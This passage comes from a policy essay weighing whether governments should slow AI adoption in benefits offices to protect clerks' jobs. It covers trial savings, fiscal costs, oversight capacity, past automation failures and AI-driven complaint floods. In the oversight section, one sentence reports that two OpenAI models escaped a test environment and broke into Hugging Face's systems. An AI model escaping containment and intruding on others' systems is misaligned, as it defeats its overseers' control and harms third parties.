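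Public employees can't receive shares in a benefits office. Kaminska suggests linking their support to demonstrable improvements in the service, and perhaps to their years of public service. Under the first option, a former clerk's income would depend on how well the software worked after the clerk left, which the clerk couldn't control. A payment based on length of service would be simpler, and the office could start using the software at once.

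## What delay costs the budget and the public

An office that keeps software out to protect its clerks' jobs gives up any savings the software would have brought. Most measurements so far cover chat assistants that help officials write, summarise and search, which are a much smaller change than software that processes a claim from start to finish.

### What the trials measured

France gave public servants an AI assistant for ten months. It cut the time they spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%, according to The Straits Times, and in June 2026 the government began extending it to all public sector workers. These savings apply only to those tasks, so an official who spends a quarter of a 35-hour week writing and a tenth summarising would save 4.6% of the week, or about an hour and a half.

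British public bodies have tested Microsoft's Copilot, a similar assistant, with very different results. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave it to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, a figure MPs have questioned. Constantin (2026) reported in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* that an NHS England trial with 30,000 people found a saving of 43 minutes a day.

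Two departments used stricter methods and found smaller savings. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it, and adjusted for differences in their jobs and enthusiasm for AI (DWP, 2026). It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random. After correcting for uneven use and survey bias, it put the saving at 2–3% of the working week, or about an hour, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

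Programmers gained more from tools made for writing code, saving 56 minutes a day in a trial across 50 public bodies (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*).

| British trial | Participants | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC | 3,000 licences, allocated at random | about 12 |
| DWP | 3,549 volunteers and nominees, compared with non-users | 19 |
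| Cross-government | 20,000 staff, no comparison group | 26 |
| NHS England | 30,000 staff | 43 |
| Coding assistants | More than 1,000 programmers | 56 |

The Copilot trials with stricter methods found smaller savings, which suggests that enthusiastic users overstate theirs. The staff and their tasks also differed, so method is probably not the whole explanation. Even the DWP trial relied on people's own accounts of their work, which nobody had measured beforehand. But AI has improved enormously since that trial, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025, so its figure is a poor guide to what an office could save with current tools.

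### Time saved and money saved

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, about 30% of them to randomly selected staff. Most users saved some time, particularly on writing, but scheduling and making images took longer. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that the evaluators found no evidence that the saved time had improved productivity. At the Department for Work and Pensions, users spent the saved time on project work, planning and support for senior leaders, none of which reduces the payroll.

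If a full-time post costs €80,000 a year, the hour a week that HMRC's assistant saves each employee is worth about €2,200 a year. An office of 100 people would gain the equivalent of fewer than three posts, so holding back an assistant like this would protect very few jobs. A deliberate slowdown would protect a significant number only if it also covered software that takes over whole tasks, where the savings are much larger.

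Those savings are likely to come from the offices a slowdown would protect. In *Government may need to rethink its search area*, Bolton and Ainsley (2026) expect British departments to save more by using AI in back-office work than by giving citizens chatbots. They work for the consultancy Baringa, which advises governments, but their view fits the exposure figures for clerical work.

AI can also bring in money without replacing anyone. HMRC credits AI and data analysis with recovering or protecting £10 billion in a year, according to *La Hacienda británica recupera y evita perder 10.000 millones con IA* (Collosa, 2026). That is about nine times the £1.1 billion that the British government has modelled in cost reductions from AI. The figure includes gains from older kinds of data analysis, and part of it is tax that HMRC believes it would otherwise have lost, so AI's own contribution is smaller.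 A government could slow the automation of clerical work but exempt fraud detection, which would displace few clerks.

British ministers have already counted on some of the savings. The Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings in October 2026, with no separate figure for AI. The Institute for Government called on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*. *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, by Harvey-Rich of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, warned against adding further efficiency targets before departments have met their existing ones. A department that slowed its use of AI would have to find the same savings elsewhere, probably by cutting services or posts.

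### Cost disease

A care worker can wash and feed roughly as many people in an hour as 30 years ago, while a car worker produces far more cars. Care homes still have to raise pay roughly in line with factories, or their staff would leave, so an hour of care becomes more expensive relative to a car. Economists use the term cost disease, an idea from the American economist William Baumol, for this rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that many US federal services cost more as wages elsewhere in the economy rise.

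Rising wages make public services cost more, but they also increase tax revenue, so higher costs don't strain the budget on their own. Suppose pay rises by 2% a year across the economy and productivity in care doesn't rise. After 20 years an hour of care costs 49% more, but incomes are also 49% higher, so the same amount of care takes the same share of income.

Ageing upsets this balance. If the number of people who need care grows by 30% while the workforce stays the same size, the country needs 30% more care workers, and care takes up a 30% larger share of national income. If each care worker could look after 1% more people every year, the country would need only about 7% more care workers.

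Governments may not want care workers to hurry, but they can save labour elsewhere. If care employs 3% of all workers, increasing its staff by 30% would take another 0.9% of the workforce. Public administration employs a little under 4% in an average OECD country, so automating a quarter of its work would free about as many people as care needs. Tony Blair similarly argues that AI can help countries afford ageing populations. The clerks would need training, and many wouldn't want care work, but governments could use the money for their salaries to pay other people to do it.

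The cost of delay depends on what AI does to wages. If it makes private workers more productive and pay grows by 3% a year instead of 2%, processing a claim by hand costs 34% more after ten years instead of 22%. If AI instead reduces demand for clerks and holds down their pay, the ministry can keep them without matching rapid wage growth. Slowing adoption therefore becomes expensive fastest when pay is rising strongly, which is also when displaced clerks are likely to need the least help.

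### The price of one kept post

Suppose a clerk's post costs the government €80,000 a year and software could do the work for €10,000. If the clerk would otherwise be out of work all year, keeping the post saves €25,000 in benefits and preserves €20,000 in taxes. The net cost is

€80,000 − €10,000 − €25,000 − €20,000 = €25,000

If the clerk would have found a similar job after six months, the government saves only half as much in benefits and preserves half as much in taxes, so the net cost rises to €47,500. If the clerk would have found one immediately, it is the full €70,000. In general, it is

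€70,000 − €45,000 × u

where u is the share of the year that somebody would have spent out of work because the post had gone. That somebody may be another applicant who loses a vacancy to the clerk. In ordinary times, the earlier estimates of crowding out imply that 100 public jobs add between 0 and 70 jobs to total employment. On those figures u lies between 0 and 0.7, and a kept post costs between €38,500 and €70,000.

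The cost per job is higher than the cost per post. At u = 0.5, the government pays €47,500 for half a year of extra employment, or €95,000 for a full year.

Much of this money goes to the clerk. If the whole €80,000 is pay and the taxes on it, the clerk takes home €60,000, which is €35,000 more than the benefits. The government loses €25,000 and the software company loses a €10,000 sale. If nobody else wanted the clerk's time, the country as a whole loses little except faster service, but if a hospital would have hired the clerk, the country also loses a year of hospital work.

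The sum also leaves out harm that doesn't appear in a budget. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that long-serving American men who lose their jobs die at much higher rates in the following year, and that a difference remains for at least two decades. In Austria, plant closures led to more spending on antidepressants, although total health spending barely changed. These are good reasons to help the clerk, but governments can do so in several ways.

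The table compares the government's yearly bill under five policies. The fourth row assumes that the clerk is out of work all year. The guaranteed job costs €45,000 including supervision, of which €8,000 returns as tax. In the last row, the clerk has found a job that costs its employer €20,000 less, and wage insurance pays half the difference.

| Policy | Spending, including software | Taxes from the clerk | Net bill |
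|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown: clerk does the work by hand | €80,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Software, and the clerk does other public work | €90,000 | €20,000 | €70,000 |
| Software and a guaranteed job | €55,000 | €8,000 | €47,000 |
| Software and unemployment benefits | €35,000 | none | €35,000 |
| Software and wage insurance in a new job | €20,000 | €15,000 | €5,000 |

Keeping the clerk and buying the software costs €10,000 more than the slowdown, but it gives the public a year of the clerk's work on something else. The slowdown is better value only if that work is worth less than €10,000, an eighth of what the post costs. Even modest help with disputed claims should be worth more than that.

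Unemployment insurance is cheap, already exists, and doesn't require proof that AI caused a job loss. But in the United States it usually replaces about half of a worker's former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and someone whose occupation is disappearing may need longer to find work. Paying benefits for longer reduces the pressure to search. Wage insurance begins only when someone takes a new job, so it encourages people to go back to work but can't help where there are no jobs. Until 2022 the United States offered it to workers over 50 who had lost jobs to trade, paying half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues report that the program raised employment in the short run without noticeably reducing earnings later.

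The net cost of a kept post is lower where benefits are generous. If the government would have paid €12,500 in benefits instead of €25,000, the net cost in the first example rises from €25,000 to €37,500. Finance ministries in countries with weak benefits therefore have the least reason to keep clerks, even though clerks there would lose the most if they were laid off.

The Dutch plan's savings of €3.5 billion a year presumably come from cutting 25,000 posts and from other measures, such as selling buildings. Dividing the total by the number of posts gives €140,000, which would therefore overstate the annual cost of keeping one official. At the illustrative saving of €70,000 per post, the job cuts would account for only half of the total.

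### Can growth from AI pay for the buffer?

Dynan and colleagues, economists at Harvard and the Brookings Institution, ask how AI would change the US federal budget if Congress did nothing. They start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, and add four scenarios for AI's effects.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer people in work | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
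|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | Everyone, in proportion | 39% of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | none | The richest fifth | 49% lower |
| Jobs lost, new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 49% lower |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% lower |

Debt falls further when the richest fifth receive all the gains, because they pay on average 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. In the last scenario, productivity grows twice as fast but debt falls no further, because all the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes at about 15%. If workers in the richest fifth had shared in the gains, debt would have been lower by 94% of GDP.

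Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only two from higher revenue relative to GDP. In the projections, pensions already being paid rise only with prices, and many public services shrink relative to private spending. But Congress has kept most of this spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. A government that keeps staff to cushion a labour shock would give up part of the projected gain.

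A rough calculation still suggests that growth could pay for a modest buffer. In the third scenario, GDP is 5% higher after ten years, and taxing the extra income at 25.9% raises about 1.3% of GDP. Suppose the government keeps 2% of all workers in posts it no longer needs, which would be half of the administrative staff in an average OECD country. If GDP per worker is €100,000, this costs 0.5% of GDP at €25,000 per post and nearly 1% at €47,500. The buffer would use between two-fifths and three-quarters of the new revenue, leaving little for ageing or for pay rises in public services. The slowdown would hardly reduce growth, because the extra productivity in these scenarios comes from private business.

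The timing is less favourable, because job losses in Levy Yeyati's fast economy peak after three years. If the 5% gain in GDP builds up evenly, it has reached only 1.5% by then and brings in about 0.4% of GDP, which is less than even the cheaper version of the buffer costs. A national government can borrow to cover the gap, but American states and cities, which employ most of the country's teachers and many of its benefits clerks, have to keep their operating budgets close to balance. Without federal money, they would have to cut staff when the buffer was needed most.

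The other difficulty is that tax systems rely heavily on wages. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that governments expect growth from AI to turn into revenue, although most OECD countries tax labour income much more heavily than capital income. If labour receives 60% of national income and the government taxes that share at 30%, the tax raises 18% of national income. If labour's share falls to 40%, the same rate raises 12%.

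Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most that any tax on labour can raise approaches zero as a share of output. Revenue would then shrink relative to the economy just when more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood propose relying more on consumption taxes, because a steady consumption tax falls on spending whether the money came from wages or shares. Countries with a value-added tax already have a system for collecting it. In a later stage, when AI systems use much of what the economy produces and people consume less of it, governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

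This is a long-run argument about machines that can do virtually all valuable work. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes taxes on AI use, looks at the shorter run. In its model, labour's share would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell. That is a very large drop, so revenue is unlikely to collapse at the start of a labour shock. But revenue can keep growing and still fall short if benefit claims grow faster.

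The choice of policy matters more in the long run. If labour's share of income keeps falling, keeping unneeded clerks on the payroll is one of the worst commitments a government can have, because it would be using a shrinking source of revenue to pay for work that software does more cheaply every year. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting now with small schemes that governments can expand quickly, such as a modern version of trade adjustment assistance, and setting triggers for larger ones. These would help even if AI caused few job losses, since other changes in technology and trade will keep displacing workers.

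### Who bears slow service

Suppose the benefits office has 100 clerks and decides 50,000 claims a year. Keeping 30 unneeded posts costs €750,000 to €1.4 million a year, or roughly €15 to €28 per claim. Each taxpayer's share is too small for most to notice, which makes the policy easy to continue.

When adoption is delayed, patients lose staff time. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff. If each saves the 43 minutes a day found in its trial, the total equals the working time of about 48,000 full-time employees. At HMRC's more cautious figure of 12 minutes, it equals about 13,500. Much of that time would come in pieces too short to add an appointment, but a hospital that is short of nurses has little reason to give it up to protect secretaries' jobs.

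Claimants bear the most concentrated losses. If rising unemployment increases claims from 50,000 to 55,000 a year and the office can still process only 50,000, the backlog after a year is 5,000 claims, or about five weeks' work. Someone entitled to €25,000 a year would then receive about the first €2,500 five weeks late. In effect, they would be lending the government money when a bank would be unlikely to lend to them.

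With software doing 30% of the work, the same 100 clerks could decide about 70,000 claims, enough to absorb the increase and clear the backlog. Offices may also need that capacity to handle the large number of AI-written complaints that Schmitz and colleagues documented. The researchers warn that charging fees, one of the quickest remedies, may shut out people with genuine claims.

There is little direct evidence on claimants, partly because DWP left its Jobcentre staff out of the Copilot trial. Some people would also rather wait for a clerk than use a machine, and the French government has promised not to accept AI that dehumanises its dealings with citizens. An office can respect that preference by using software only to prepare the file for a caseworker. If it uses no such software, claimants wait longer for benefits to protect clerks' jobs, including claimants who have just lost their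 own jobs to AI, such as bank tellers.

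## Does a state that adopts slowly lose the ability to oversee AI?

Vaintrob's competence argument is that governments that adopt AI slowly will lose oversight capacity, meaning the staff, skills, tools and legal powers to examine and control AI made or used by others. This loss is much harder to see than a slow office, which claimants notice quickly.

Slowing AI adoption in clerical offices would weaken oversight only if officials who use AI in ordinary services learn how it works and fails, their knowledge reaches the people who regulate AI, and those regulators can act on it. Each step is plausible, but governments have fallen short at every one.

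### What officials learn by using AI

A caseworker who has seen a chatbot invent a rule will probably check the next answer more carefully. But staff learn less when they use AI in secret or when a supplier runs it for them, and both are common. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who make policy on AI in British public services or work with it. Some described council employees "secretly" pasting confidential case notes into ChatGPT. Employees who hide their use of AI can't report its mistakes, so the council can't learn from those mistakes.

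US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Among systems whose developers the agencies identified, contractors had worked on 72% of those in full use but only about half of those still in preparation. One explanation is that agencies can build prototypes but need suppliers to run them at scale. If so, the suppliers learn the most about how the software behaves with real claimants.

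Federal agencies must record how they test and monitor any AI that is the main basis for important decisions, such as whether to pay a benefit. Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of such systems in use. Agencies have adopted AI rapidly without keeping the records others would need to learn from their experience.

### Does the knowledge reach regulators?

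In Britain, Lyu and colleagues found that national policy did not yet reflect what councils had learned about AI, and that national guidance was too general to solve councils' problems.

Better reporting would help with only some kinds of oversight. A benefits office can discover that its software misreads handwritten forms or wrongly refuses people with irregular earnings. These findings are useful to a regulator supervising the software that banks and employers use for similar decisions, but they are of little use in judging whether a new model could help somebody attack a power grid.

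In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The EU would not have learned of it any sooner by using more software in benefits offices. The law was also an obstacle, because the AI Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

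### Staff and powers in late 2026

The European Commission has had strong powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models, require access to them and order changes. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it can also shut them out of the EU market.

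The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

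Few people are available to read the answers. In June 2026 the Commission reported that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, Stan (2026) put the unit at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Associated Press reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people, but in late September the New York Times still counted about 40 in the safety unit.

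The EU AI Office struggles to recruit experts. Its job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must also be EU citizens. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, pays more than the civil service usually does and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs.

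| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140 (June 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | Over 40 in the safety unit | About 90 technical staff |
| Funding, as reported in 2025 | €46.5 million | £100 million at launch |
| Legal powers over AI companies | Documents, tests, ordered changes, fines | None of its own |

The EU has the legal powers but fewer specialists than Britain. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several organisations and researchers warned that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example about test results and how much computing power a company has used.

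The United States has neither strong powers nor a stable team. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reported that the director of the federal AI testing centre resigned in July. By November the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that critics fear officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry.

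The White House is relying partly on outside auditors. According to Reuters, it announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the year. Vaintrob proposed independent auditors as a substitute in case the government stayed slow. But these companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors under a voluntary agreement, and the minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The government will still need its own experts to judge whether an auditor ran the right tests.

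The British institute grew to about 250 people in two years while most government offices were only trying out AI assistants. In the United States, agencies' use of AI multiplied while the testing centre lost its director. Two countries are too few to settle the question, but these cases suggest that oversight capacity depends more on funding, salaries and political support than on how much AI government offices use.

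### Three automated systems that failed

Governments have also automated benefits badly, and the experience didn't teach them in time.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. The records gave yearly income, but entitlement depended on fortnightly income, so the system often divided the yearly figure by 26. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way. The software applied a simple rule and did not use machine learning.

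From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' records and could accuse people of fraud without any official looking at the case. It sent a questionnaire to people whose records didn't match and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. The penalty was four times the disputed amount. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings and found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS also followed rules that people had written.

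**Childcare benefits, the Netherlands.** This is the only one of the three cases that involved a learned model. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. The officials couldn't see why an application had scored highly, but people made the decisions that ruined families. The tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

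Government lawyers in Australia warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful, and a Dutch tax authority lawyer advised in 2017 that the authority should compensate parents, but their superiors did not act on the advice. An Australian royal commission found that officials also misled the ombudsman investigating Robodebt. Most of the pressure for change came from outside the agencies, from claimants, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. Since 2023, the Dutch data protection authority has had a department that coordinates the oversight of algorithms, so the scandal did improve oversight, but only years after the families were harmed.

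Michigan needed experienced staff to check its automated fraud findings by hand before it sent out the accusations, but it reportedly cut about a third of the agency's workforce instead. A check of 20 findings would, on average, have found about 19 of them wrong. A deliberate slowdown to protect jobs would not have been the right remedy.

### Faster citizens and firms

A government that keeps AI out of its own offices can't stop people from using AI to write to them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) used language models to search for services in 12 countries and identified the 84 cases of agentic flooding mentioned earlier from the 2,288 services this produced. It counted a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit, demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source had blamed AI.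 Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84.

Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. People usually still submitted the chatbot's text themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Firms have a motive to add to these submissions, because some already file compensation claims in bulk for a share of the payout.

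Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Their method could also miss many cases, because officials may not notice when people use AI to fill in short, structured forms. AI agents are now much better at using websites, so the next wave of submissions may not need a person to file them.

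Oversight bodies are receiving more complaints too. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, almost five times as many as in 2024. It linked the rise to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The supervisor had no power to deal with most of the complaints, but staff still had to read them. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that rising complaints are putting pressure on the Ombudsman's team of about 75. In Britain, Rosenbaum obtained figures from a dozen complaints bodies for *Generative complaints* and found a broad increase, though none of them seems to have formally analysed how much of it is due to AI.

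A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could research and submit an appeal against a council tax band for about 12p. An official's time costs about £27 an hour at the average British civil service salary, so spending an hour on the appeal would cost the state more than 200 times what the sender paid.

Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and made it harder to submit requests in 14. An office that refuses AI can still redesign its forms, charge fees, limit the number of requests or hire more people. If appeals take up a tenth of the work at the benefits office with 100 clerks, and their number rises by 55%, as cases did in the German courts, the office needs five or six more clerks to handle them by hand. A supporter of the buffer might welcome the extra jobs, but the office would have to find the money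 and train the recruits while its backlog grew.

Fees and limits work faster, but they can shut out people with genuine claims, so Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to prepare before a surge. They suggest finding out which services are most exposed, adding digital identity checks to those, and clarifying which responses the law allows. A government could do all of this without replacing any clerks.

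### Slow offices and fast regulators

A government might therefore replace clerical work slowly while investing quickly in regulators, model testing, security and procurement. Vaintrob's list of agencies that should move first lends some support to this approach, though Vaintrob doesn't propose holding the others back.

Expanding oversight quickly would be cheap. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on the Czech news site AI Founders. If each new specialist cost €150,000 a year including overheads, the 124 additional staff would cost €18.6 million a year. The same money would keep only about 390 to 740 clerks, at the earlier estimates of €25,000 to €47,500 for each unneeded clerical post.

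How well the two halves can be separated depends on what they share.

Testing advanced AI models takes specialists, and a regulator can hire them whether or not benefits offices use AI. The British institute has recruited from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the EU AI Office from Google and the University of Oxford. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that advisers asked the European Commission to appoint AI officers for its own administration by mid-2027. The Commission had already begun enforcing the rules on AI companies by then.

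Supervising how organisations use AI is different. From December 2027, EU rules will apply to high-risk AI, including systems that help decide who receives benefits or gets a job, and national authorities will do much of the enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, 高 reported. The best inspectors would probably be people who had worked with such software on real cases, and a complete slowdown would leave a country with fewer of them.

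A benefits office could train some staff to oversee AI without cutting posts. If it handles 50,000 claims a year, it could run the software on 5,000 of them while clerks decide the same claims in the usual way. If the software gets 2% wrong, staff will see about 100 mistakes, enough to learn which kinds of claim it handles badly. If comparing the two decisions takes half an hour per claim, the trial will take one to two clerks' time for a year. The office would then have to pass the results to regulators, which British councils and American agencies have often failed to do.

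Regulators can't investigate discrimination in benefit decisions if the records are on paper or in incompatible systems, and software can't process claims until the same records are in order. Putting them in order also removes clerical work, because some of the tasks file clerks and data entry keyers do are needed only when records are in a poor state. A government that slowed this work to protect those jobs would also slow its own investigators. Converting old records takes extra staff for a few years, so the clerks could stay on to do it.

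Officials learn to judge suppliers partly by buying from them. Lyu and colleagues report that Microsoft has won public AI contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". Buying more software won't fix this if every council negotiates alone. A central team could run a few purchases, insist on seeing error rates, and write contracts that let regulators inspect the software. Other offices could use those contracts when they were ready to adopt.

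All public agencies need to adopt AI for security quickly. Even an office where clerks decide every claim by hand has email and a claims database, and criminals can use AI to attack both.

### Experts are easy to lose

The two-speed plan fails if the government cuts the specialists it is trying to recruit. American agencies posted 318 technical job adverts that mentioned AI skills in 2024, the most on record. From the start of 2025 to spring 2026, they posted 160 for full-time jobs that required AI expertise, according to Brookings.

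Agencies probably also lost some of the experts they had just hired. The Biden administration had planned to hire about 250 people with AI and related skills by summer 2024, and 500 more over the following year. New federal employees serve a probationary period of up to three years, when they are easier to dismiss. When the government cut its workforce in early 2025, many AI experts had worked there for less than a year. According to Brookings, it is unclear how many of them agencies lost simply because they were easier to dismiss.

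Voluntary cuts have a similar problem. An AI specialist can find a better-paid job more easily than a file clerk can, so exit payments and pay freezes are more likely to make the specialist leave. Transformer reported that at least two people left the EU AI Office for the better-funded British institute in 2025. The Trump administration is recruiting technical staff from industry for two years at a time. They bring current knowledge but may leave just as they have learned how an agency works.

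A government can slow AI adoption in its clerical offices and still keep its experts, and it can lose them even if it adopts quickly. The danger comes from cutting staff across the board, as the Dutch government's plan for its inspectorates may do. Brookings suggests that linking AI to job cuts may have made American officials more hesitant to adopt it. A government that wants to protect both jobs and oversight would have to exempt its regulators, testers and security staff from hiring freezes, and protect recent recruits during their probation. It would also have to pay these staff well while keeping clerks' pay the same.
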